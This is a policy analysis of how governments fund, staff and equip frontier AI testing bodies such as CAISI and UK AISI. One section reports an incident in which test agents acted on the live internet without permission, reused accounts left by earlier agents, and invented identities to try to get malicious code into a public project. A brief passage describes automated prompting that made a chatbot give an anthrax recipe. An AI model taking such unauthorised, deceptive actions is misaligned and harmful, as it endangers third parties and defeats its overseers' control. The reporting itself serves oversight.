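The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes such a site for the United States, as part of a much larger CAISI. The memo estimates that the whole enlarged agency, including 80 to 150 technical staff, would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. IFP's $84 million annual budget for CAISI falls within that range of running costs.

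The facility would have 128 to 512 processors, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Renting 512 for a year at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $11 million, which suggests that processors would be only a small part of the total cost.

Security would probably cost far more. The memo calls for Security Level 5, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against the most capable foreign governments. It cites a warning from the consulting firm Gladstone AI that neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough to stop an attack by such a government. The core of the facility would be air-gapped (physically cut off from outside networks). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires each group of machines holding weights to be in a single building, and large transfers out of it to be made on encrypted drives.

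Under the plan, security research and procurement for such a facility would begin within six months, construction would start after 12 to 18 months, and full capacity would come only after that. In the meantime, CAISI could run sensitive tests on classified computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The Federation concedes that if a secure site weren't ready in time, CAISI couldn't hold model weights without an unacceptable risk of theft.

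Casper and colleagues propose avoiding that risk by giving evaluators deep access while the weights stay with the developer. This would be cheaper than a new facility and wouldn't create another copy for spies to steal. It works less well when the government can't show the developer the test. The Federation gives the example of tests that use information about nuclear weapons design. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* similarly claimed that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A secure enclave might eventually keep both the weights and the test secret. Until one works for frontier models, classified tests are the best argument for a government facility.

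If the test ran in a government facility, the developer wouldn't see the prompts and couldn't change the model during the test. But the developer would still choose whether to supply the weights and which version to send, and the government would probably need its help to use them. Casper and colleagues note that retraining a model depends on code and settings that its developer may have refined over weeks or months, and that evaluators would waste effort recreating them.

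### The cost of containing a model

Whichever computers run the test, the evaluator has to contain the model. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains how models the institute was testing came to target real people and organisations in July 2026. To compare two simulated networks, the institute had seven models attack them in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents acted on the live internet without permission.

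The report counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

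UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and hadn't told the agents to stay off outside systems. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Trial runs on an open model might have caught that fault, but they wouldn't have fixed the whole problem, since some agents with correct instructions misbehaved too.

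The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It also halted related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It later suspended further tests of Mythos and reported the incident to the UK's cybersecurity and data protection authorities, according to Eastern Eye.

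UK AISI is adding finer controls on what agents can reach from its simulated networks, and staff have to justify any internet access. It is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It is also adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way, and reviewing past tests for similar behaviour.

These measures take security engineers, monitoring staff and extra preparation time, which a budget of tokens and processor-hours doesn't include. Cutting off the internet entirely, as an air-gapped facility does, would be simpler. But the evaluator would then have to install every tool in advance, and the test would be less like a real attack.

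### Which route suits which test

The table assumes that the evaluator runs any simulated systems on isolated machines of its own.

| Test | Most suitable route for running the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards of a released product | Ordinary paid service | The account, request limits and any changes to the model |
| Dangerous abilities of an unreleased closed model | Developer's systems, with safeguards off | The version supplied, the length of access and the number of tokens |
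| Retraining a closed model or studying its internals | Developer's systems with deep access, or work at its offices | Which methods and data the evaluator may use |
| Closed model tested with classified material | Secure government facility | Whether to supply the weights, and which version |
| Open-weight model, short test | Rented cloud | Nothing once the weights are public |
| Open-weight model, long research project | Public supercomputer | Nothing once the weights are public |
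| Safety research that trains new models | Public supercomputer | Nothing |
| Trying out tasks and grading transcripts with an open model | Rented cloud or public supercomputer | Nothing |

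## Finding and keeping qualified testers

A team that tests frontier models has to combine professions that rarely work together. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four UK AISI researchers trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. That took machine-learning skill, but a team also needs a microbiologist to judge whether the recipe would work and a statistician to work out how reliably the attack succeeds.

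### Which skills governments already have

| Skill | Work in a test | Where most of the experts are |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research and engineering | Bringing out a model's full ability, attacking its safeguards, studying its internals | AI companies, some universities |
| Offensive hacking | Building simulated networks, judging whether an attack would work on a real one | Intelligence agencies, the military, security companies |
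| Biology and chemistry | Writing questions about weapons, judging whether the answers are dangerous | Weapons laboratories, defence research, universities |
| Nuclear weapons science | The same, using classified information | Weapons laboratories |
| Statistics and measurement | Deciding how many attempts to make, checking that a test measures what it should | National measurement bodies such as NIST, universities |
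| Infrastructure and security | Running the tests, containing the model, protecting weights | AI and cloud companies, intelligence agencies |

Governments have the most expertise in subjects they have long kept secret. IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help CAISI build tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. CAISI is also part of a measurement institute, NIST, whose *Careers at CAISI* lists measurement scientists, software engineers, and specialists in cyber and biological security among CAISI's staff.

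Elicitation is the skill governments lack most. People learn it by training and testing large models, and few outside the developers have the models or compute to practise. In a September 2026 advert for its Misuse Red Team, the AI Security Institute asks for hands-on experience of training, retraining or evaluating language models, and says its technical staff include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

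People who have both machine-learning skill and a security clearance are especially rare. UK AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor visas, but Developed Vetting, the clearance for its most sensitive work, usually requires at least ten years' residence in the UK. The institute required this clearance in its advert for chemistry and biology researchers, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, and warned that it was largely restricted to UK nationals. CAISI requires every employee to be a US citizen, which rules out foreign researchers at American universities and AI companies.

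Vetting also takes time, and candidates with an offer from a developer may not wait for it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

A team can reduce its need for staff with security clearances by dividing the work. Much of the research on evaluating models doesn't require classified information, so uncleared engineers can handle elicitation on ordinary tasks while a few cleared specialists write and judge the sensitive ones.

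### The pay gap

CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist in December 2025 at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The upper figure is the Washington maximum on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, and IFP uses it as the typical salary for a technical employee. IFP multiplies that salary by 1.8 to cover the government's other costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee, but a recruit comparing job offers would see only the $195,200 salary.

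UK AISI's September advert offered between £65,000 and £145,000 depending on seniority. The top salary is about $195,000, almost exactly the American limit. At that level, the civil service base salary is £74,605, and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top level.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive total compensation of twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers get five times the cap or more. With the cap at $195,200, those amounts are about $390,000 and at least $976,000.

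Security specialists in public research can earn much less than UK AISI's staff. In June 2026, The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post for an offensive security researcher paying £45,505 to £51,465. Candidates had to be eligible for Developed Vetting.

| Job | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| Offensive security researcher, Alan Turing Institute | about $61,000–$69,000 |
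| Researcher or engineer, UK AISI | about $87,000–$195,000 |
| AI research scientist, CAISI | $120,579–$195,200 |
| New PhD at an AI company | about $390,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | about $976,000 or more |

The table somewhat overstates the pay gap, because the company figures are total compensation, which usually includes shares, while the others are salaries. The gap is still far too large for a testing body to close. Paying 20 senior researchers five times the federal salary cap would add $15.6 million a year, more than CAISI's funding of about $15 million for 2026.

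Nonprofits don't have to follow government pay scales, but they need donors who can fund higher salaries. METR is funded mainly by donations and competes directly with developers for researchers. It has said that its ability to grow its team is the main limit on doing more and better research, and that fundraising limits its recruiting because AI companies' pay has risen so steeply.

Some people take testing jobs despite the lower pay. The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026) reports that many UK AISI employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. It also reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He said he had enjoyed his work at Google but thought the stakes were too high to stay.

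Freedom to publish also attracts researchers. FAS notes that many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs, despite much lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their work. UK AISI advertises opportunities to publish. CAISI made itself less attractive to researchers when it stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026.

### How large the teams are

UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, plus people working on policy, strategy and operations. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff in July 2026, which suggests that CAISI had a few dozen people. METR's website listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff on 24 November 2026, not counting its leadership and policy teams.

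IFP's $84 million budget for CAISI would pay for roughly 185 people at $350,000 each, after setting aside money for overheads, contracts and computing. IFP assumes six to ten technical employees for each support employee, and says this matches UK AISI and METR. METR's own staff list has fewer than four technical employees for each operations employee. Some of METR's leaders may also do technical work, but IFP has probably allowed too few people for support work such as security, hiring and legal agreements.

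Larger testing teams seem to find more vulnerabilities. Transformer points out that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI, which has the larger team, and none found by CAISI. Staff numbers probably explain only part of the difference, because UK AISI also has more money and computing power, and CAISI may have reported problems that the developers didn't publish.

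### Ways to hire, and how they fail

The simplest route is to hire people directly and exempt them from normal pay limits. IFP says CAISI could pay senior researchers above the General Schedule cap under NIST's special pay authorities for senior scientists, or by hiring into the "excepted service", which has its own hiring rules. UK AISI's technical allowance has a similar purpose. Such exemptions narrow the gap with industry pay, but even a salary twice the federal cap would only match what AI companies often pay new PhDs.

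Federal jobs have also become less secure. In February 2025 the Trump administration targeted CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in its mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the organisation was so new, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). CyberScoop reports that NIST as a whole has lost more than 700 positions since President Trump took office, many through resignations. A researcher who takes a pay cut to enter public service could still lose the job within months, and any new testing body would have the same problem while most of its staff were on probation.

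For now, a shortage of posts limits CAISI's growth at least as much as its salaries do. On 30 September 2026, all six of its teams said they weren't hiring. UK AISI's website showed no open technical roles on 23 November, but the institute had been recruiting for its red team until the end of September and may have finished a hiring round.

Temporary assignments avoid some of these difficulties because the person keeps a job elsewhere. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US agencies borrow people from universities, other levels of government and certain nonprofits, but not from AI companies. Agencies can also lend staff to one another, and in a "non-reimbursable detail" the lending agency keeps paying the salary. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers.

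Borrowing staff from other agencies works well when CAISI needs a weapons scientist for a few months, but badly for the engineers who maintain a set of tests, because they take their knowledge of the tests with them when they leave. The lending agency also loses someone it may need. IFP calls these arrangements piecemeal and says they wouldn't be enough even for its minimal version of CAISI, which would cost $26 million a year.

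Fellowships could bring in younger researchers. CAISI's Applied Systems team already takes part in an associateship programme run through the National Academies, which considers applications only in February and August. IFP wants Congress to pass the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation that could raise outside money for larger fellowship schemes. Congress has considered versions of the bill in two successive terms without passing it. FAS doubts that a foundation could provide technical staff on the scale needed over many years. Because industry could contribute to the foundation, a developer might also help pay the people who test its models.

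FAS would rather create a new federally funded research centre for AI, which it calls the National AI Laboratory. Its staff wouldn't be civil servants, so it could pay them more, and they could publish and choose long-term research problems. A first version with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

Setting up such a centre takes about 18 months, judging by recent examples. The government announced its plan for a national cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract in September 2014. By the time a new AI centre opened, developers would have released several more generations of models. Being allowed to pay more also doesn't guarantee that a centre has the money to do so. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or roughly $186,000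 per person for all its costs, which is about half of what IFP allows for each CAISI employee.

Even with a new centre, the government would still need its own experts. Under federal rules, the Commerce Department would have to show that it had enough expertise to judge the centre's work. CAISI would therefore need some of the same scarce people to oversee the centre, and might have to compete with the centre to hire them.

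Contractors can start sooner and supply skills that a tester needs only occasionally. For example, a security company could build a simulated network while government staff ran the test. IFP's full budget for CAISI includes about $7 million a year for contracts and grants. But a company with the right skills may already work for the developers, as Gray Swan does for OpenAI. Some companies also lack the clearances for national security work, as Representative Gottheimer has argued. A tester that contracts out too much may lose the staff who can judge the contractor's work.

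Developers could lend their own employees, who know the models best. An engineer who helped train a model might need only an afternoon to show an evaluator which tools and settings bring out its full ability, saving weeks of trial and error. These loans would also cost the evaluator little if the developer kept paying the employees' salaries.

An engineer on loan from an AI company would still depend on that company for pay and career prospects while helping to test its model. An engineer who helped design the test would learn what it contained and how the evaluator scored it, and would still know this after returning to the company. The engineer might also unintentionally steer the evaluator away from set-ups that the company had already decided weren't worth trying.

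Evaluators can get most of the benefit of borrowing developer staff without adding them to the team. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other evaluators, for example, can include time with the company's researchers. Developer staff can explain the model and fix faulty connections, while the evaluator's own employees choose the tasks, score the results and write the conclusions. If an evaluator does borrow an employee, it should keep them away from tests of models made by their own company or its direct rivals, and that restriction would leave them with little to do on most frontier tests.

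### Shares, future jobs and past employers

Most people who know how to elicit a frontier model's abilities have worked for a developer or could do so next. This can create three kinds of conflict of interest.

Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to identify. A tester who owns part of a developer could lose money by reporting a serious fault. The sums can be very large. Anthropic's value, for example, rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026. Employees of private companies often receive part of their pay in shares, which can be difficult to sell, and FAS says that such holdings complicate government hiring.

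Hopes of a future job are harder to detect because they need not involve any payment or gift. A tester who wants to join OpenAI in a year has a reason not to embarrass it now. Governments may be making this conflict of interest more common by recruiting people for short periods. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI should attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A short tour makes the pay cut bearable, but it also means many testers will soon be looking for work, and the developers are the highest-paying employers in their field.

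Having worked for a developer can bias a tester for or against it. Former employees may trust colleagues they liked, or share the company's assumptions about which risks matter. Those who left because they thought the company was reckless may be too quick to believe the worst. Concerns about conflicts of interest can also extend to people who never worked for a developer. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports allegations that White House staff had a conflict of interest because of their ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. If governments disqualified people for links that distant, they would have few experts left to hire.

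The United States and the United Kingdom have treated former developer staff very differently. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only just realised where Burns used to work. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason for his removal. The White House doesn't seem to have been applying a general conflict-of-interest rule, since Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July.

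Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became UK AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister. The government then made her the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The British approach doesn't seem to have made the institute timid. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including models from Anthropic and Google. A different staff might have found more gaps or described them more harshly. But a team without developer experience might have missed some of them, so excluding former employees would probably do more harm than hiring them under clear rules.

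### What conflict rules can do

The usual rules for conflicts of interest are divestment (selling shares that create a conflict), recusal (staying out of work that involves a particular company) and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period makes someone wait before testing a former employer's models, or before taking a job with a company whose models they have tested. US law already makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that would affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job.

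There is little evidence on how well these rules work in AI testing. The clearest example of divestment is Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's co-founder and chair, who had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, a decision he called "expensive". The sale removed his direct financial interest in Anthropic's success, but one case can't show that divestment changes what testers report.

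Hogarth's experience shows why the divestment rule may put people off. He was a technology investor when he joined. A younger researcher whose savings are mostly in a developer's shares would have more to lose, on top of the pay cut. Divestment should still be a firm requirement for anyone who tests models or approves the results, because an evaluator can check that a person has sold their shares but not whether owning them affected a judgement.

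Recusal hurts an evaluator most when its team is small. If CAISI had three experts in biological misuse and two had come from OpenAI, full recusal would leave one person to test OpenAI's models. A narrower rule would let the former employees help with elicitation, where their knowledge is most useful, but have someone else score the transcripts and approve the report. Elicitation is also safer to assign to them because a colleague can rerun a successful attack to confirm it. An attack that someone chose not to try is harder to notice, so a second person should also work on elicitation independently.

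Long cooling-off periods suit this field poorly. A researcher's knowledge of a developer's methods may be several models out of date a year after leaving, so a long wait before testing would remove much of the reason for hiring them. A one-year ban on joining a developer after leaving a testing body could cost a senior researcher close to $1 million in lost pay, which would discourage many from taking a temporary job there. A ban of a few months would be easier to accept if the testing body kept paying the researcher's salary. Testers should also have to report any job talks with a developer as soon as the talks begin, and stop working on that developer's models.

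METR tries to reduce conflicts of interest where it can, and promises that its reports on companies will disclose any that remain. With disclosure, an evaluator can use an expert it couldn't replace, and readers know to look more closely at that person's part of the work. They can do so only if the evaluator also reports who did what and gives enough evidence to check the result, which is difficult when much of that evidence is classified or belongs to the developer.

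## Funding a government testing body

More money would ease a government tester's staffing problems, but legislators may ask why taxpayers should fund tests that developers and private evaluators already run. There are four arguments for public testing: some tests need secrets that only the state holds, a tester shouldn't depend on the company it tests, public decisions need knowledge the market won't supply, and safety findings benefit people who don't pay for them.

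### The case for public testing

An evaluator needs classified knowledge to judge whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, but not to measure how well it writes software. OpenAI made a similar argument in a blueprint for federal AI law published on 2 June 2026, which said that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing. Khan (2026) examined the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan agrees that the government has these assets but warns that CAISI will struggle to use them. Many belong to agencies outside the Commerce Department, and the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements don't exist in usable form. More money for CAISI would help here only if those agencies cooperated.

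A tester that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer, and public funding removes that reason. The usual objection is that governments can't check everything themselves. For example, US agencies rely on private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to handle. Khan doubts that this applies to frontier models, since only about five companies make them, and thinks government testers could be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry. But counting companies underestimates the work, since testing 12 releases a year in three subjects would mean 36 test campaigns. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private testers would be reasonable if the volume of testing grew.

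Even with public money, CAISI depends on developers' goodwill, because it gets the models it tests through voluntary agreements. OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop some of its methods together with developers. Khan considers some industry input unavoidable, since much of the expertise is inside the companies, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. Otherwise the government could end up endorsing standards that the industry wrote for itself.

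Companies mainly test for what they need to know to build and release their own models. IFP wants CAISI to produce "answers the market won't", such as how far Chinese developers trail American ones, whether foreign models contain backdoors, and whether attackers could exploit AI systems already running on secure government networks. Officials need this information to set export controls or decide which models agencies may use, but no single company would earn much by providing it.

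This is a good argument for a public body that chooses its own questions, but not for one that repeats every test. IFP assigns few staff to tests of general ability because industry already does them well, and it expects people outside government to do much of the research on detecting backdoors. Nonprofits such as Epoch AI also publish results that governments can use for free.

When an evaluator publishes a flaw in a widely used model, every user benefits, including those who paid nothing. Each user therefore has a reason to let others pay, and too few people do. In a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) gave the example of CAISI's research on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helps businesses avoid unsafe products. A government could also solve this problem by paying private evaluators and requiring them to publish. If the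 government keeps the findings secret, most of the benefit is lost, although a developer can still fix a flaw it learns about privately.

Of these arguments, only the need for secret information requires a government to run tests itself. The others justify spending public money, but some of that money could go to outside evaluators.

### What CAISI receives

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund for fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP counts half of the loan toward 2026, for a total of about $15 million that year.

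That total overstates CAISI's lasting income, because both of those years are over and agencies may have to repay such money. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), in February 2024 the agency that runs the fund set a minimum repayment of 50% for new investments, and since May 2025 it has given priority to full repayment.

CAISI would spend about $8.6 million of the $10 million on tokens for the 36 campaigns, even if it ran only the best set-up in full each time. The remaining $1.4 million would pay for four employees at IFP's figure of $350,000 each. CAISI would therefore have to run fewer or cheaper tests, or get its compute from someone else.

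For fiscal 2027, the president asked Congress for $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, tests of Chinese models and studies of AI progress. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities caught much of the government unprepared.

Congress hasn't yet passed a budget that would provide the money. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) approved its spending bill for the Commerce Department and several other agencies 32 to 28 on 13 May. The bill would give NIST about $1 billion, which is $160 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). NIST could still give CAISI more, but it would have to make deeper cuts elsewhere.

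Senate appropriators had released their own drafts by mid-November. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that the chair had not said when the committee would debate them and that a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December. Stopgap laws generally continue the previous year's funding, so CAISI probably began fiscal 2027 with about $10 million and no new loan money.

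The administration could find some money without waiting for Congress. IFP suggests drawing on NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of the flexible money. If Congress also cut NIST's budget by $160 million, NIST's other laboratories would have to absorb both losses. The Commerce Department also has a smaller fund for one-off expenses, which would suit equipment better than permanent staff. Other agencies could buy tests from CAISI, but IFP regards that as a stopgap.

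### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of what CAISI needs range from $26 million to $155 million a year, mainly because they assume different duties.

| Body or proposal | Annual cost | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Current staff and tests |
| IFP's limited CAISI | $26 million | Basic tests and baseline standards |
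| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Current work, faster testing and more tests of Chinese models |
| IFP's fully equipped CAISI | $84 million | All of CAISI's readiness tasks under the AI Action Plan |
| UK AISI | £66 million (about $89 million) | Testing and safety research |
| Federation of American Scientists' enlarged CAISI | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Testing, research, emergency advice and a high-security computing site |

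UK AISI's annual budget is usually given as £66 million. This roughly fits the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

IFP talked to people at leading evaluation organisations, then estimated the staff needed for each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI in July 2025. It compared the results with the size of teams such as UK AISI. In the $84 million version, building tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, and monitoring AI progress and running tests would cost $13.7 million. Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries would cost $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government would cost $3.5 million. The other $32 million would cover leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing.

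At the $26 million funding level, CAISI would still test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, including weapons, hacking and backdoors. But it could do little to guide the intelligence agencies' work on foreign AI, and it would lack the capacity to write plans for AI incidents into industry standards.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an enlarged CAISI that would also warn the president in an emergency, do long-term safety research and run a site secure enough to hold model weights. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, the plan's 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $28–53 million a year. That leaves between $39 million and $102 million for everything else, including other staff and the secure site.

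UK AISI's budget probably understates its resources, because other public budgets paid for the supercomputers it can use. Comparisons between countries can exaggerate what a tester needs. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it matched the UK's spending on testing as a share of total government spending. But testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so this comparison is a better guide to political priorities than to costs.

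A government choosing between these estimates should first decide whether its tester will hold model weights. If developers keep the weights and give access on their own systems, IFP's $84 million is the better starting point, though the tester will need more money for computing if it is to examine every major release thoroughly. If the tester has to run closed models alongside classified data, it will need something like the Federation's secure site.

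### Who wants a larger public tester

CAISI has supporters in both parties and among the companies it tests. In April, members of the House urged appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). Michael Kratsios of the White House told Congress in July that CAISI would benefit from more resources. In a report on the automation of AI research, IFP has since repeated its call for at least $84 million a year.

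OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it enough money, flexible hiring powers and access to classified computing. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. If it missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks.

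OpenAI's support shows that a leading developer is willing to let the government test its models before release and sees a need for more public capacity to do so. OpenAI still may not accept a tester that could block a release. Khan notes that the rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. OpenAI would also gain a single set of national rules and a say in how CAISI measures some risks. Taxpayers would apparently pay for the tests, rather than developers through a levy.

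Anthropic published a rival plan eight days later for a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Such a system would need findings that could survive a legal challenge from a developer, and would probably need more staff and documentation than OpenAI's version.

### Bills before Congress

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 to advance the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law. The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI would still need appropriations, because an authorisation permits spending but doesn't provide the money. Cooperation with companies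 would remain voluntary, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, both want more than $20 million. Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million and removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, but withdrew both amendments. He said it wasn't yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needed. Twenty million dollars would be double CAISI's appropriation but less than IFP's minimal version would cost.

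Obernolte is also working on a broader law with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would make CAISI permanent, set safety rules for frontier models, and override many state AI laws. Khan reads the draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. At that level, Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing to limit CAISI more than ordinary computing, which is comparatively cheap. Ordinary computing is cheap for routine tests, but thorough testing of every frontier release could cost tens of millions of dollars in tokens.

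The American AI Security Act, the November bill sponsored by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would make the NSA's reviews compulsory. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would have to resubmit a model after major changes. According to MeriTalk, they would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

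Gottheimer's bill would generally require a developer to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, whereas OpenAI's plan would leave the decision to the developer. Both proposals have the weakness that the developer can release the model if the government misses its deadline, although Gottheimer's bill first allows one 30-day extension. Khan, writing about OpenAI's plan before Gottheimer introduced his bill, argued for either matching the tester's funding to its workload or replacing automatic release with a limited extension.

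Because the NSA would carry out the reviews, giving CAISI more money wouldn't by itself prevent missed deadlines. Congress would also have to make sure the NSA had enough testers or could use CAISI's.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The House Science bill appears to have got no further than committee approval, and Gottheimer's bill is with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

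### Public money and political control

The most serious objection to relying on public testers is that the government that funds them can also silence them. CAISI's recent history supports this objection.

CAISI has had no permanent director since the summer of 2026. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April, his successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI stopped publishing its findings in June, after reports that it had been ordered to stop. On 26 June, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, and in August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press found in November that CAISI still wasn't publishing.

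The White House has also been taking closer control of the centre, beyond the informal reporting that former officials described to the Associated Press. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. These accounts come largely from unnamed officials.

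Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could change or tone down CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also worries that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, political control could affect which tests CAISI runs as well as what it reports.

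Others think the closer tie could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence, because warnings achieve little if nobody with power hears them. Two organisations that want a larger CAISI also want it closer to the top of government. IFP wants it to advise senior officials directly, and the Federation of American Scientists would let CAISI's director submit threat assessments for the president's daily intelligence briefing. So far, though, the closer tie hasn't produced a larger appropriation.

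CAISI can advise the White House without giving it control over what CAISI publishes. There is no public evidence that officials have altered a CAISI finding, but the halt in publishing makes such interference harder to detect, because outsiders can't compare CAISI's results with those of other evaluators or notice that a worrying result is missing.

Steadier funding would give politicians less leverage over CAISI. The Federation proposes a five-year authorisation, a dedicated line in the federal budget and a review after three years by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Regular reviews could expose a decline in the quality of CAISI's work. But these measures would not stop a president from dismissing CAISI's director or ordering it to keep its findings secret.

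Private evaluators are also vulnerable to pressure, because a developer can cut off their access. The trouble at CAISI is therefore a reason to have several testers with different funders, so that no single government or company can silence them all.

### A tester without a model

UK AISI has far more money and staff than CAISI, but the UK has no major frontier developer. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Politico and Bloomberg reports described in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and justified the request by saying that the developers were American companies.

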